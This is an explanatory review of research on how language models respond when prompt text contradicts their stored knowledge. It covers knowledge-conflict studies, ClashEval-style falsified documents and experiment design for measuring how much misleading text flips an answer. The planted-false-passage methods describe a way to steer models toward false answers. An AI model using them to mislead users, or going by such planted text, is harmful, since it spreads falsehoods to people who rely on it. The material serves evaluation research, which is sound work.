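# Whether language models shift abruptly or gradually to misleading context

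## What is a conflict between stored knowledge and context?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting what comes next from the text so far. It is trained on a very large body of writing, and its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, come to encode many facts. The model can therefore often answer a question correctly without supporting material. Whatever it can answer without such material is its stored knowledge, which researchers mostly call parametric knowledge because the weights are the model's parameters. The other source of facts is the context, the text in the prompt, which may include a document, a web page or the user's own remarks. A knowledge conflict occurs when the context and the stored knowledge support different answers to the same question.

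*Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives a simple example. When asked for the capital of the Kingdom of France with no supporting text, the model answers Paris. The researchers then had ChatGPT write a short passage stating that the capital is Néma, a town in Mauritania. The passage cites the French government's website and places the royal palace in Néma. The model then answers the question again with this passage in the prompt.

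The model may still give the stored answer, Paris, or switch to the context answer, Néma. It may also name a city that neither source supports, or abstain by saying that it cannot tell. These last two outcomes are not rare. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, planted false names in passages and read 40 of the model's answers that matched neither the stored answer nor the planted one. In nearly half of them, the model had made up something that was not in the passage. For example, when the altered passage gave "Chile" as the meaning of "El Pollo Loco", the model answered "the oiled bird". A few others were artefacts of scoring, such as "the astros" for "the Houston Astros", which a strict string match counts as a different answer.

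How often a model abstains depends partly on whether the experimenter offers the option. Xie and colleagues made every question a multiple choice between the stored answer, the context answer and "Uncertain". When every passage in the prompt contradicted the stored answer, ChatGPT chose "Uncertain" on 0.2% of questions from PopQA, a set of short factual questions, and on 5.6% from StrategyQA, a set of true-or-false questions that take several reasoning steps. When the passages disagreed with one another, it chose "Uncertain" on about a third of the StrategyQA questions.

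At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, and a decoding rule picks one. The simplest rule, greedy decoding, always outputs the most probable token. Suppose a model gives Paris, its stored answer, a probability of 99% when there is no misleading context. A weak passage supporting Néma leaves Paris at 55% and Néma at 40%, so greedy decoding still outputs Paris. A slightly stronger passage puts Paris at 47% and Néma at 48%, and the output changes to Néma. Anyone who records only the answers will see no effect and then a complete reversal, although each probability changed by only 8 percentage points between the two passages.

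Longpre and colleagues found signs of such hidden movement when they compared their model's confidence in its answer before and after they falsified the passage. On questions from its training set where the model kept its original answer, its confidence was lower with the false passage in 63% of cases. The effect is modest, since we would expect about half if the passage made no difference, and the figure doesn't measure how much confidence changed.

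### When following the context is an error

A conflict does not by itself show which side is true. Many developers build their products on the assumption that the context is the better source. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search component finds documents relevant to the user's question and adds them to the prompt, and the model uses them to answer. *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* (Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2024) gives several reasons why this is useful. Training a large model takes months, and facts go out of date in the meantime. Most people who use a model did not train it, and they may need it in a field very different from those covered by its training text, which also contains errors. *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2026) adds the everyday case of a user who supplies information more recent than the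 model's training data.

Kortukov and colleagues took questions that models had answered wrongly without any context, and gave the models real documents that contained the right answer. For example, the stored answer for the disease Nikola Tesla caught in 1873 was malaria, but the document gave cholera. Across six question sets, three open models kept the wrong stored answer on between 0.1% and 6.2% of questions. When they changed their answer, the new one was not always right. Llama2-7B, a small model from Meta, switched to the right answer on 77% of the questions on average and to a new wrong one on 21%. Still, a model that always kept its stored answer would have got all of these questions wrong.

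Accepting the context is an error only when the context is false and the stored answer is true. *HealthContradict* (2025), which tests models on biomedical questions, measures this error and its opposite separately. One measure is the share of initially wrong answers that stay wrong after the model receives correct context. The other concerns initially correct answers that become wrong after the model receives incorrect context. Changing a model to reduce one of these errors may well increase the other, since both depend on how much weight the model gives the context.

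The correct answer also depends on what the user asked for. If the user asks what a passage claims, the correct answer is Néma, even if the passage is false. Sun and colleagues gave models this kind of task, with instructions to answer only from the passage. Newer models still rely on stored knowledge when they should not. GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, scored about 31 points lower when the passage made an implausible claim that contradicted its stored knowledge than when the passage agreed with that knowledge.

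Misleading context is text in the prompt that supports a false answer to the question asked. The basic measure of its effect is the acceptance rate, the share of questions on which the model gives that false answer. This rate is meaningful only if the model could answer correctly without the context, and experimenters differ a good deal in how carefully they check this. Xie and colleagues collected each model's answer without context and its background for that answer, discarding replies of "Unknown". They then showed the model its own background passage and dropped the question if the answer changed, which happened on 4.7% of PopQA questions for ChatGPT and 16.6% for Vicuna-33B, an open model. Sun and colleagues counted an answer as stored knowledge only if the model gave it for every rewording of the question under greedy decoding and rejected the alternative.

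### Where the question came from

Longpre and colleagues worried that models ignore the documents they receive. They trained T5, a family of language models from Google, to answer questions from Natural Questions, a standard collection of real users' questions, using one retrieved passage per question. To create a conflict, they replaced every mention of the correct answer in a passage with another name of the same type. One altered passage about the First World War stated that the United States had declared war on Taiwan in April 1917. When asked whom the US fought, the model still answered Germany.

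Their main measure was the memorization ratio, M = p_o / (p_o + p_s), where p_o is the share of questions on which the model gives the original answer and p_s is the share on which it gives the substitute. The ratio can mislead because it leaves out questions on which the model gives any other answer. If a model keeps the original answer on 20 questions out of 100, gives the substitute on 48 and says something else on 32, its memorization ratio is 20/68, or 29%. The model accepted the false answer on 48% of the questions, not on the remaining 71% as the ratio might suggest.

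Longpre and colleagues (2021) report that the model trained on Natural Questions went back to the original answer up to 20% of the time, and that a second model, trained on questions about news articles, did so up to 75% of the time. Kortukov and colleagues read the paper in the same way. Later writers often summarise the study in a single number. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) says models kept the stored answer in about 47% of cases, a figure that does not appear in the 2021 paper.

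The memorization ratio varied widely within the study. For the model trained on Natural Questions, it was 29.5% on questions from the training set and 1.5% on new questions whose answers had not appeared in training. On questions whose answers had appeared in training, the ratio rose from under 15% to 50% or more as model size increased from 60 million to 11 billion weights. It also depended heavily on how the researchers trained the reader. When they mixed passages with swapped names into the training data, the 29.5% fell to 2.6%, which suggests that the model's reliance on memorized answers came largely from the original training procedure.

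The 1.5% is also hard to interpret because Longpre and colleagues kept only questions that the model had answered correctly with the true passage, and did not check whether it could answer them without one. On unfamiliar questions, the model may have taken its answer from the passage both times, with no stored answer to conflict with it. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) points out more generally that a low memorization ratio cannot distinguish a model that gave up its original answer from one that never had it.

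A year later, *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) gave the first sign that the result was fragile. It used the same kind of name swap, but with a reader that took in several passages at once. Where retrieval was reliable, the memorization ratio stayed below 3.6% on Natural Questions and below 8.5% on TriviaQA.

Xie and colleagues suspected that passages made by swapping names were a poor test, because the rest of the text could still point to the old answer. For example, when ChatGPT was given a sentence that called London the capital of the USA but also mentioned the Washington Monument, it answered Washington D.C. They therefore had ChatGPT write new passages supporting the new answer, and used a separate program to check that the passages did support it. They tested eight models, including the March 2023 version of GPT-4. The models, especially the three commercial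 ones, still tended to keep their stored answers when names were swapped, but the same models mostly followed the newly written passages.

Later writers often cite a figure of 96% from the study by Xie and colleagues. It matches one result, in which ChatGPT was tested on PopQA with two passages that both opposed its stored answer. The memorization ratio was 3.7%, so about 96% of the answers followed the context. Across all eight models, that share ranged from about 84% to 98% on PopQA and from about 55% to 97% on StrategyQA. A good part of the 96% may be correction rather than deception, because the study also kept questions that a model had answered wrongly from its stored knowledge, and for those on PopQA the new passage argued for the true answer. Before any filtering, ChatGPT gave about as many wrong answers as right ones on PopQA.

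The comparison between the two kinds of passage is the strongest part of the study, because the models stayed the same and only the presentation of the false text changed. Xie and colleagues attribute the difference to the new passages' coherence, which is plausible, but the passages differ in other ways too. The Néma passage states its answer outright and appeals to an official source, while the London sentence mentions the capital only in passing. Jeripity Venkata's own experiment suggests that outright assertion may account for much of the effect. He placed a single sentence asserting a false answer, with no supporting argument, before each of 450 PopQA questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed it 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. Many of his questions were obscure, so in some cases the models probably had no correct stored answer. Even so, one sentence had about the same effect as the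 whole paragraphs Xie and colleagues gave older models.

Jeripity Venkata argues that the field has been treating different situations as the same, and he attributes the gap between the 2021 and 2023 results to the quality of the false text. On either explanation, the two experiments test near-opposite extremes of how strongly the context supports the false answer. One swaps a name into a passage that still contains many clues to the old answer, while the other uses a fluent passage with no opposing evidence. Xie and colleagues also tried a few mixtures of up to four passages, and models gave an answer more often when a larger share of the passages supported it. But this result is an average over many questions at a handful of settings, and it would look much the same if a model flipped abruptly on every question, at a different point each time.

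They looked at probabilities only for Llama2-7B. Among 1,000 questions on which that model had switched to the answer in a false or opposing passage, it gave the context answer a probability of at least 95% in 91.3% of cases. (The paper's text says "memory answer" here, evidently by mistake, since the accompanying plot shows the context answer.) The small number of intermediate probabilities is consistent with a sharp threshold, but equally with a gradual rise that had neared its maximum because the model was given a whole fluent passage. To tell these apart, an experimenter has to increase the amount or strength of the misleading context in small steps and record the probability of the false answer at each one.

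## What would count as an abrupt shift, and how can it be tested?

The result of such an experiment depends on what the experimenter plots against the dose, which is the amount or strength of the misleading context. The experimenter can plot the probability of the false answer to a single question, whether the model gives that false answer, or the acceptance rate, which averages over many questions. One of these measures can change abruptly while another changes gradually, so two experimenters can study the same model and reach opposite conclusions.

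### A worked example

Suppose that only two answers are possible, the stored one and the false one, and that p is the probability of the false one. The log-odds of the false answer are log(p / (1 − p)), also known as the logit. They are zero when the two answers are equally probable and negative when the stored answer is ahead. This scale is convenient because independent pieces of evidence add up on it. The simplest assumption is that every unit of misleading context adds the same amount:

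log(p / (1 − p)) = a + bx

Here x is the dose, a is the log-odds of the false answer with no misleading context, and b is the change in log-odds with each additional unit of dose. Solving for p gives p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + bx)), an S-shaped curve called the logistic curve.

Two numbers describe the shift. The switching point is the dose at which the false answer becomes more probable than the stored one, which happens where a + bx = 0, at x = −a/b. The transition width is the range of doses over which p rises from 10% to 90%. The log-odds rise from about −2.2 to 2.2 over this range, so the width is about 4.4/b. How late a shift comes therefore does not determine how abrupt it is. On some questions, a model may keep favoring the stored answer through a great deal of false text and then switch to the false answer within a single sentence.

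Let a = −4 and b = 1. With no misleading context, the odds against the false answer are about 55 to 1, and each unit of dose multiplies the odds in its favour by about 2.7. The switching point is 4, and the transition width is 4.4, from a dose of 1.8 to 6.2. The table compares this question with a separate set of 100 questions. On each of those, the probability of the false answer jumps from almost 0 to almost 1 at a single dose, and the doses at which these jumps occur are spread evenly from 0 to 8.

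| Dose | Probability of the false answer, one question | Greedy answer, same question | Acceptance rate, 100 questions that each jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | stored | 0% |
| 2 | 12% | stored | 25% |
| 4 | 50% | tie | 50% |
| 6 | 88% | false | 75% |
| 8 | 98% | false | 100% |

For the single question, the probability rises smoothly, but the answer under greedy decoding switches abruptly, once, at a dose of 4. In the set of 100 questions, the answer to each question switches abruptly, but the acceptance rate across the set rises in a straight line.

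The switching points need not be evenly spread. If they cluster around a dose of 4, so that the model has switched its answer on 12 of the 100 questions by a dose of 2 and on 88 by a dose of 6, the acceptance rate can follow the same S-shaped curve as the probability on the single question. The same numbers could then describe either one question on which the model shifts gradually or 100 on which it switches abruptly. Conversely, if all 100 questions have the same gradual probability curve as the single question and the model decodes greedily, its answers all switch at a dose of 4, and the acceptance rate jumps from 0% to 100%. The shape of either curve therefore can't be inferred from the other.

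The same problem arises in research on how models learn during training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work on the internal workings of neural networks, describes a theory in which models acquire separate units of ability, each possibly quite suddenly. In this theory, a model's total error still falls smoothly because some units matter for common text and others only for rare text. The survey also describes the opposite case, in which many small components of a network develop gradually but their combined effect changes sharply.

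Real questions have more than two possible answers, so the false answer can overtake the stored one before reaching 50%. In the earlier example of the capital of France, Néma led with 48% against 47% for Paris. The logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities is a better measure to follow. *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable* (Hu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) calculates it as a logit gap. Logits are the raw scores a model gives every token before computing probabilities, and the gap is the false answer's logit minus the stored answer's. It is negative while the stored answer is ahead. In the example, the gap moves from about −0.32 with the weaker passage to 0.02 with the stronger one, a small change that happens to cross zero.

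The decoding rule also affects the transition width. Many systems draw the next token at random according to its probability, and a setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The software divides every score by the temperature before turning the scores into probabilities. With two answers, the log-odds become (a + bx) divided by the temperature, so the width is proportional to the temperature and the switching point doesn't move. In the worked example, a temperature of 1 gives a width of 4.4 and a temperature of 0.1 gives 0.44. Greedy decoding is the limit as the temperature approaches zero. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) uses very low temperatures to detect whether a provider has altered its model. At these temperatures, tiny changes in the model's weights strongly affect the output for inputs on which two tokens tie for the highest score. A prompt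 at the switching point is such an input when the two answers are the leading candidates, so adding a few words can also change the model's answer.

### How a scoring rule can create a jump

An earlier dispute in machine learning depended on the same difference between a smooth quantity and a score with a threshold. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) defined an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. On some tasks, performance stayed near chance across a range of model sizes and then rose steeply, a change the paper described as a phase transition.

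Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that most of these jumps resulted from the researchers' choice of score. Suppose a model must get L tokens right in a row, as in adding long numbers, and gets each one right with probability p. If the tokens are independent, the probability of a fully correct answer is p^L. With five tokens, raising p from 50% to 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% raises the score from 3% to 8%, 17%, 33% and 59%, so steady improvement on each token looks like a late surge in the score. Schaeffer and colleagues admit that tokens are not really independent, but the approximation matched the published curves fairly well.

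They tested the idea on the GPT-3 family by having the models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. The models seemed to gain the ability suddenly when an answer counted only if all of it was right. The same outputs improved smoothly with model size when the researchers counted how many digits would have to change to make the answer correct. Small test sets had also made the gain look more sudden, because a test of 100 questions can't reliably detect an accuracy well below 1%. With more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance.

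Schaeffer and colleagues then examined BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models. More than 92% of the emergent abilities that other researchers had identified on these tests appeared under two scores. One is exact string match, which requires the whole output to be right. The other gives a point only if the correct option has the highest probability. When they rescored one family of models with the Brier score, which uses the squared error of the predicted probabilities, the jumps disappeared.

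Both of these scores have close counterparts in research on misleading context. Recording only the greedy answer is all-or-nothing, like the multiple-choice score, but it tracks the false answer instead of the correct one. Requiring the model to reproduce a long false answer word for word has the same effect as exact string match, so the model may appear to adopt a five-token false answer later and more abruptly than a one-token answer.

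Later work found jumps that remained when researchers changed the score. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) plotted models' results against their training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Accuracy on two multiple-choice tests began to improve only once the loss had fallen below a certain level. The probability of the correct answer and the Brier score showed the same turning point. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models trained on addition that differed only in their random starting conditions. The models fell into separate clusters of good and bad performers, and the clusters remained under a continuous measure of error. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), describes an experiment in which Gu and colleagues trained models on a mixture of invented biographies and ordinary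 web text. How well the models learned the biographies changed sharply with model size and with the share of biographies in the mixture, even when measured by a continuous loss.

Barez and colleagues conclude that the choice of score explains some of the reported jumps but not all. That seems fair, since a continuous score can't create a jump by itself but can still show a steep change. All of this evidence comes from changing the model's size or training. Misleading context changes only the prompt, not the weights, so neither side's findings settle how a model responds to it. The same check still applies, though, so an experimenter who sees a jump in the answers should look at the probabilities behind them before concluding that the model's behaviour changed abruptly.

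### Measuring change in the whole output

The measures described so far require the experimenter to decide in advance which answers to track. In *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models*, Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues (2024) adapt a method from physics that avoids this choice. They vary one quantity in small, equal steps and look for where the model's whole output distribution changes most.

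For each point halfway between two neighbouring values, they take the L values just below it and the L values just above it. They average the model's output distributions within each group, which gives P_left and P_right, and measure the distance between the two averages. One of their measures is the total variation distance:

D = ½ Σ |P_left(y) − P_right(y)|

The sum runs over every possible output text y. D is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no output in common. A peak in D marks where behaviour changes quickly. A larger L smooths out isolated oddities, while a smaller L responds to more local changes.

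Arnold and colleagues estimate the distance from samples because it is impossible to sum over every possible text. In their preferred version, they take an output from one group and use its probability under each group to calculate q, the probability that it came from that group rather than the other. The measure is the average of 2q − 1. It is 0 if an ideal observer could only guess which group an output came from, and 1 if the observer would always be right. They chose it as a compromise between sensitivity and numerical stability.

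Their simplest demonstration varies a whole number, T, in the prompt "T is larger than 42. True or False?" and uses more than 10,000 short outputs for each value. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model trained to follow instructions, the distance peaked clearly around 42 and was fairly flat elsewhere. A chat-trained version of Meta's Llama 3 also showed the peak. The base versions of both models, which lacked this additional training, did not, and neither did Pythia, a family of open research models.

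Arnold and colleagues infer that the instruction-trained models can order whole numbers and the base models cannot. The flat curves are weaker evidence than the peaks, since a base model may not treat the prompt as a question to answer. The demonstration is also an unusually easy case, because the correct answer changes at 42, so a model that can do the task should change its answer abruptly there. In the France example, the correct answer stays the same however many sentences support Néma.

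A peak may also have a cause unrelated to the question under study. When the prompt was only a number, all the Pythia models showed a peak between 2020 and 2021. The likely reason is that the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, represents numbers just below 2021 as one token and those from 2021 upwards as two. The same problem could affect experiments that gradually move a false number away from the true one, as ClashEval does. Arnold and colleagues also found peaks during training where a model's output changed at a single checkpoint and then returned almost to what it had been. They identified these by comparing the checkpoints on either side.

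A peak also does not show that the change is abrupt. In the worked example, with doses one unit apart and L = 1, the distance is 0.03 between doses 0 and 1 and 0.23 between doses 3 and 4. The peak correctly locates the switching point, but the transition is gradual. More closely spaced doses can distinguish a gradual change from an abrupt one. With doses half a unit apart, the largest distance falls from 0.23 to 0.12, because the same total change is divided among twice as many steps. If the probability jumped from almost 0 to almost 1 at a single dose, the largest distance would stay close to 1 however small the steps became.

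*Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) offers another way to compare whole distributions. It represents each combination of a model and a type of prompt by the probabilities the model assigns to a fixed set of responses. It uses the term "prompt shift" for the movement in this representation when the prompts change. The study examined only a few changes, such as repeating the prompt or adding "Let's think step by step", but the method would presumably also work with a graded series of false passages.

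### Designing the experiment

The doses have to cover the whole range and be close together compared with the transition width. In the worked example, testing only doses of 0 and 8 would give 2% and 98%, which looks like a perfect step. Testing only 3, 4 and 5 would give 27%, 50% and 73%, which looks like a straight line. A sensible procedure is to start with widely spaced doses across the range and then add more around the switching point. Most studies of how many documents or conversation turns it takes to flip an answer use a whole document or turn as the smallest dose, so they can't reveal a gradual rise within that unit.

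The experimenter must also decide what counts as one unit of dose. Ten copies of the same sentence may have a different effect from ten different sentences making the same claim, even if the total length is similar. Kaplanski (2026), in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, found such a difference when he repeatedly fed GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, its own output and inserted other text partway through. He grouped the resulting texts into clusters by similarity. After large insertions of varied text, 74% to 79% of runs ended outside the cluster they had been in before the insertion, compared with 54% to 58% after insertions of repeated copies of the same text.

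Ideally, the experimenter reads the probability of each answer directly from the model. Some commercial services do not provide these probabilities, so the experimenter must instead ask the same question many times at an ordinary temperature and count the answers. This takes many samples near the switching point. If the true probability is 50%, an estimate from 25 answers has a standard error of 10 percentage points, while 400 answers reduce it to 2.5. With only 25 answers at each dose, chance alone can make a smooth curve appear to have abrupt steps.

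Tests also need a control without misleading text, because outputs vary at random. Kaplanski compared each run that received inserted text with a matching run that did not, and counted how often the two ended in different clusters. The rate rose with the length of the insertion, which ranged from 5 to 400 tokens, and levelled off near 67%. In a logistic fit, it crossed 50% at about 40 tokens. But two runs with no insertion ended in different clusters about 35% of the time, so the inserted text added only about 15 percentage points at 40 tokens, and at most about 32 at any length. Kaplanski worked mostly with one model and measured where a text ended up, not whether the model accepted a falsehood. But an acceptance rate needs the same correction if a model sometimes gives the false answer without misleading text.

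A second control should use text of the same length that is unrelated to the question. A longer prompt may lower the probability of the stored answer regardless of its content, for example because the question is further from where the model must answer. Subtracting the effect of the neutral text at each dose leaves the effect of the false claim. Kaplanski recommends a similar comparison among gibberish, coherent text on another subject, and text written to steer the model.

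The experimenter should draw a separate curve for each question before averaging, because questions may differ in the shape of their response as well as in their switching points. Hu and colleagues tested six open models with 1.5 to 7 billion weights by repeating the same assertion up to 1,000 times after a question. Some answers flipped almost immediately, some changed only after many repetitions, and some never changed. Eventually, further repetitions had little effect on the output distributions. Hu and colleagues also prove that, under idealised conditions including an unlimited context window, the logit gap approaches a fixed limit for each question. If that limit is negative, repetition alone cannot make the false answer overtake the stored one.

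The formula a + bx can't describe such a question, since it implies that any positive b eventually brings the false answer close to 100%. A more flexible curve has a floor f and a ceiling c:

p = f + (c − f) / (1 + e^−(a + bx))

The floor is the rate at which the model gives the false answer without misleading text, and the ceiling is where the response levels off. The curve is halfway between the floor and the ceiling when a + bx = 0. This is the switching point only if the false answer overtakes the stored one there. If the ceiling is too low for the false answer to overtake the stored one, there is no switching point.

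The experimenter can then compare how well a single step, a logistic curve and a straight line describe the results. A fair test is to fit each one to some of the doses and check how well it predicts the results at the others, because extra adjustable parameters can improve the fit to the original data without improving predictions. A logistic curve approaches a step as b grows very large, and its middle section is nearly straight, so the estimated transition width, with its margin of error, is more informative than which curve fits best. The comparison also requires probabilities or repeated samples. With only one greedy answer per dose, a step will fit perfectly whenever the answer changes just once, even if the underlying probabilities changed gradually.

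### Does the shift reverse at the same dose?

Hysteresis is dependence on the path taken. Suppose a model switches its answer from Paris to Néma after four misleading statements, and switches back only after three of them have been withdrawn or countered, leaving a net dose of one. At a net dose of two or three, the model then answers Paris if the dose is rising and Néma if it is falling.

To test for hysteresis, the experimenter raises the dose in steps, lowers it again through the same values, and compares the two curves. *When Regulation Has Memory* (2026), a study of artificial agents, measures the signed area between the curves, which is positive if the falling curve lies above the rising one. It averages the areas from many paired runs and reports a confidence interval, so that the conclusion does not depend on how two averaged curves look on a graph. Suppose the curves plot the probability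 of a false answer and have the same shape. If the model switches to the false answer at a dose of 4 on the way up and back at a dose of 2 on the way down, the area is about 2 units of dose.

The hysteresis test makes sense only if something carries over from one step to the next. A language model's weights do not change while people use it, and its output probabilities depend only on the text in the prompt. If the experimenter starts a fresh prompt for every dose, the rising and falling curves must coincide apart from sampling noise. *Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics* (2026) illustrates this with agents that simulate an emotional state. An agent with no memory of its previous state had a hysteresis area of zero by construction, and the area grew as the designers gave the simulated emotion more inertia.

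In a conversation, the earlier turns stay in the prompt, including the model's own replies, so there is some reason to expect path dependence. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) measured how far a model's earlier behaviour in a conversation persists in its later answers. Persistence was strongest for refusals and weakest for hallucinations (false statements that a model makes up), and it faded when the conversation was incoherent. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 showed largely the same patterns as the open models. However, the study doesn't compare how much text is needed to change an answer with how much is needed to change it back.

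A conversational test should therefore add false statements one at a time, then corrections one at a time, and record the probability of the false answer after each. The prompt is longer during the corrections than during the false statements, so the test needs a control conversation with the same statements in another order. If the false answer is more probable when the corrections come first, the model may just be giving more weight to recent text. The experimenter should also repeat the test with the model's own replies removed. A reply of "Néma" adds to the text supporting the false answer, and it could produce hysteresis even if the user's false statements left no lasting effect.

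### Why a steep curve is not a phase transition

In physics, a phase transition is an abrupt change in the large-scale behaviour of a system with many interacting parts. When water boils, for instance, its density drops suddenly. Density is an order parameter here, a single quantity that distinguishes one phase from the other.

The interaction between the parts is essential. *Hysteresis in magnets* (2025) describes a model magnet made of many small units called spins, each pointing up or down. A spin flips when the combined influence of the external field and its neighbours changes direction. Its flip alters the influence on its neighbours, some of which may flip in turn, so a slight change in the field can set off an avalanche of flips. Questions put to a language model in separate prompts do not influence one another, so even if the answers to many of them switch at similar doses, one switch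 does not cause the next.

A logistic curve can arise without any interaction. The probability that a single isolated spin points along an external field follows a logistic curve as the field grows stronger, and the curve is steeper at lower temperatures. The steepness also depends on the units. A transition that takes 200 words looks gradual if the dose is measured in words and abrupt if it is measured in long documents. The curve is smooth for any finite b, however large.

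Physicists therefore look at how a transition changes with the size of the system. In a finite system, the change is always somewhat gradual but becomes sharper as the number of interacting parts grows. A language model has layers, weights and a context length, and it is not obvious which of these, if any, corresponds to size. The number of test questions certainly doesn't, because if their switching points are spread evenly from 0 to 8, the acceptance rate rises just as gradually with 10,000 questions as with 100.

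Researchers who study language models often use the term "phase transition" loosely. Arnold and colleagues apply it to any sudden qualitative change in a system's behaviour as some quantity varies. When they raised the temperature of a small Pythia model, its output changed from sensible to random, and their distance measure peaked at a temperature of about 0.5. They found a similar peak in a much simpler program that picks words by overall frequency and ignores how words affect one another. They concluded that "crossover" was probably a better name for the change.

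Stronger evidence would combine several measurements. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) cites simultaneous abrupt changes in several continuous measures, including a model's vocabulary and the length of its words, as evidence that the model reorganised itself during training. Krakauer and colleagues, as summarised in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, argue that no performance curve, smooth or abrupt, can show whether an ability is emergent in the technical sense. They say researchers would also have to find a simpler description of the network's internal workings that causally explains the behaviour.

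## Does acceptance depend on how close the false claim is to the truth or the question?

An experimenter can make misleading context stronger or weaker without changing its length, by altering what the text claims or how it words the claim. "Semantic similarity" can refer to several properties of such a text, which can vary independently. Answer distance is how far the false answer is from the true one, in number or in meaning. In the question about the capital of France, Lyon is a less distant false answer than Néma because Lyon is a French city. Query similarity is how closely the passage matches the wording or meaning of the question. Fluency is how naturally the text reads, regardless of what it claims.

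A common measure of query similarity is Jaccard similarity, the number of distinct words two texts share divided by the number that appear in either. For the question "What is the capital of the Kingdom of France?", the sentence "The capital of the Kingdom of France is Néma" scores 0.75 because the two share six of eight distinct words. "French kings have governed from Néma since 1850" scores 0, although it supports the same false answer. Replacing Néma with Lyon in either sentence changes the answer distance but not the score.

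Fluency is harder to separate from answer distance. Researchers often measure fluency by perplexity, which is low when a language model can easily predict the text. An unexpected false answer is hard to predict, so a passage about Néma will probably have a higher perplexity than the same passage about Lyon, even if both are equally good English. Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues compared several collections of test passages in *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2024) and found the highest perplexities in CounterFact, a set of short statements built from templates. They attribute this to CounterFact's design, which targets simple knowledge conflicts.

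### Distance from the true answer

*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) appears to be the most detailed study of how a false answer's distance from the truth affects whether models accept it. It tested models current in mid-2024, so its percentages describe an earlier generation of models. Wu and colleagues used GPT-4o to write 1,294 questions from documents in six domains. The drug doses came from UpToDate, a reference site for doctors, and the news came from Associated Press articles published in March 2024. Olympic records, years, personal names and places came from Wikipedia. Each model answered a question first without the document and then with it, under an ordinary instruction to use the retrieved text.

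They replaced the answer in the document with false ones at varying distances from it. They multiplied doses, records and news figures by ten factors from 0.1 to 10, and moved years by up to a century in either direction. They changed names and places slightly, significantly or comically. In that order, "Bob Green" became "Rob Greene", the fictitious "Bilgorn Grevalle" or "Blob Lawnface", and Miami became Fort Lauderdale, the invented Marisole or Miameme.

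The table shows results for conflicts where the stored answer was right and the document was wrong. The third column gives the acceptance rate.

| Model | Kept the stored answer | Gave the document's answer | Gave another answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 58.5% | 31.3% | 10.2% |
| Claude Sonnet | 43.6% | 40.1% | 16.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 38.8% | 49.0% | 12.2% |
| Llama-3 | 20.8% | 52.9% | 26.3% |
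| GPT-4o | 32.7% | 60.8% | 6.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 23.7% | 62.6% | 13.7% |

Claude Opus accepted fewer false answers while still using documents when they were correct. When only the document was right, it gave the document's answer 90.1% of the time, almost the same as GPT-4o's 90.3%. Llama-3 also accepted fewer false answers than GPT-4o, but it kept fewer true ones, because on about a quarter of these conflicts it said something else. All of these rates depend on the distances that Wu and colleagues chose. A test made up only of near misses would presumably have produced higher acceptance rates.

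In every domain, models followed the document less often as its answer moved further away. Wu and colleagues fitted straight lines to the results, and the lines for the more accurate models started lower and fell more steeply. At the same distance, Claude Opus followed the false document 30% less often than GPT-4o. The paper defines distance inconsistently, as the gap from the model's stored answer in the text and from the reference answer in the plot's caption. These are the same only when the stored answer is right.

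Acceptance also fell as the model's confidence in its stored answer rose. Wu and colleagues could obtain token probabilities for GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama-3. They averaged these over each answer given without a document, sorted the answers into ten bands by that average, and fitted a line relating acceptance to probability in each domain. The slopes ran from −0.1 to −0.45. A slope of −0.45 means that a model follows the document 4.5 percentage points less often for each 10-point rise in the probability of its stored answer. The relationship was relatively strong for years and weak for news, but news is a poor test of stored knowledge because GPT-4o could answer only 8.8% of those questions without the article.

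They then tried to correct the models with the same probabilities, keeping the answer given without the document whenever its average token probability was higher than that of the answer given with it. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy over all the conflicts from 61.5% to 69.3%. The two sets of probabilities had very different distributions, so they also tried comparing each answer's percentile rank within its own set, which raised accuracy to 75.4%. The share of conflicts in which GPT-4o wrongly followed the document fell from 30.4% to 10.7%, while the share in which it wrongly kept its stored answer rose from 2.1% to 8.5%. (The 30.4% is half of the 60.8% in the table, apparently because this calculation also gives equal weight to conflicts in which the document was right.) GPT-4o's probabilities therefore contained some information about which source to trust, even on questions where its answer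 followed the document.

A false document had less influence when it was one of several. Wu and colleagues added four more documents to each question, chosen for their similarity in meaning, and repeated the test on two models. In conflicts where only its stored answer was right, GPT-4o chose the context 38.3% of the time, down from 58.2% with a single document, and kept its stored answer 53.5% of the time, up from 35.5%. Claude Opus chose the context only slightly less often, 23.7% of the time instead of 28.7%, and most of that difference went to answers that matched neither the context nor its stored answer. It also followed correct documents less often, 77.8% of the time instead of 90.1%. The extra documents may have reduced the false document's influence because they made the context longer or because some of them supported the true answer, and the comparison cannot separate these explanations.

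### A band of acceptance on one question

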